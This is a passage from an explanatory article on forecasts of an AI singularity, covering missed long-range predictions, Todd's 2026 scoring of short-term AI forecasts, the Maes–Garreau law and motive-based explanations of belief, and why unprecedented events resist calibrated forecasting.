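Yudkowsky's second prediction also failed. Around 2001, his institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Some of Kurzweil's narrower predictions have come true. In 1990, he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

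Missed predictions of a singularity are weak evidence that one will never come. Before an event happens, any prediction of it is either pending or too early, as would have been true of predictions of powered flight in 1902. The misses are much better evidence against the methods behind the predictions, since Good and Yudkowsky both thought that a few decades would be enough.

### Todd's eighteen months

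Over shorter periods, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
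| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
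| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, so the typical forecaster missed the first two by more than he did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts came closer. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

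He traces many of his errors to one mistake. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Misjudging that trend would have been enough to get the first three rows of the table wrong, so those misses count for less than three independent ones.

Other forecasters did well over the same period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked for forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters were also close on tests of software engineering and computer use. They were far too low only on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 per cent and AI scored 82. So the error Todd found wasn't universal, though these forecasters may have had an easier task because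 they were looking less than a year ahead.

Todd's list also relies on benchmarks, which may overstate AI's abilities, since OpenAI's models manage much shorter tasks in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the gap between benchmarks and real research widened between June and October 2026. The revenue figures are harder to dismiss, because customers were paying for something. But revenue doesn't measure whether AI can improve itself, and the cautious forecasters were right about the economy as a whole.

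### Explaining beliefs by motive

Critics have long compared belief in a singularity to religious prophecy. In both, believers expect a moment that will end death and scarcity for those who live to see it. A character in a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Critics also say that people predict the singularity will arrive just in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after a researcher and a journalist who had noticed the pattern.

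The ages in the table are only weak evidence for the law. They seem to fit it, since only Kurzweil would need an unusually long life to reach his predicted date, 2045, but almost any date within 40 years falls within the lifetime of a young or middle-aged writer. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in 2012 on 95 predictions of AI and found no support for it. More than a third of the predictors, whatever their age, expected AI in 15 to 25 years. That pattern is also a reason for suspicion, because a date in that range is near enough to excite people but too far away for the predictor to be proved wrong soon.

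In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. If researchers always thought AI was 20 years away, that date would have moved a year later every year.

Commercial interest may partly explain optimism at AI companies, whose staff often own shares. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement suspects that "talking your own book" is part of the reason AI experts expect larger economic gains than economists and superforecasters do. But superforecasters, who have no such stake, gave slightly earlier dates than the experts in the 2026 panel. The company leaders, who had the most to gain, also did best in Todd's scoring.

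The opposite bias is towards normality, the habit of assuming that dramatic change won't come. The assumption is usually right. If each of 100 predicted upheavals has a 2 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says no will be right about 98 times, but those forecasts won't help anyone identify the upheavals that do happen. Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on political questions over a year or so, where assuming little change is often wise, and this may be why they underestimated AI.

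Unfamiliarity with the arguments, rather than self-interest, can explain some of the disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

Even a proven motive would not show that a belief is false. Suppose you give a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, and a company's chief executive would assert it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the executive assert it should raise your estimate only to about 21 per cent. The motive makes the testimony very weak evidence for the claim, but it gives you no reason to lower your original estimate.

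Edward Jenner predicted in 1801 that vaccination would annihilate smallpox. People could fairly have suspected him of wishful thinking, since he was promising deliverance from an ancient disease, and of self-interest, since Parliament soon paid him £10,000 for his discovery. He was right because the vaccine worked, though eradication took until the late 1970s.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

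We can check a weather forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast, but we have no such count for a singularity. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, makes a similar point about AI takeover, saying that no model or comparable set of past cases supports a number, so any figure is somebody's opinion.

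Good scores on other questions don't fill the gap, and experts and superforecasters scored about equally well on the short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament anyway. Adding respondents doesn't help much either when they share the same evidence, because their forecasts aren't independent.

Surveys can still refute claims about opinion. They show that AI researchers as a group neither dismiss the intelligence explosion nor expect it. Large shifts in opinion are also informative, because they show which observations surprised people.

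Conditional forecasts are more useful than dates because people can check them against measured progress without waiting for a singularity. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. If AI reaches the specified level and progress doesn't accelerate, those who expected a large speedup will have been wrong.
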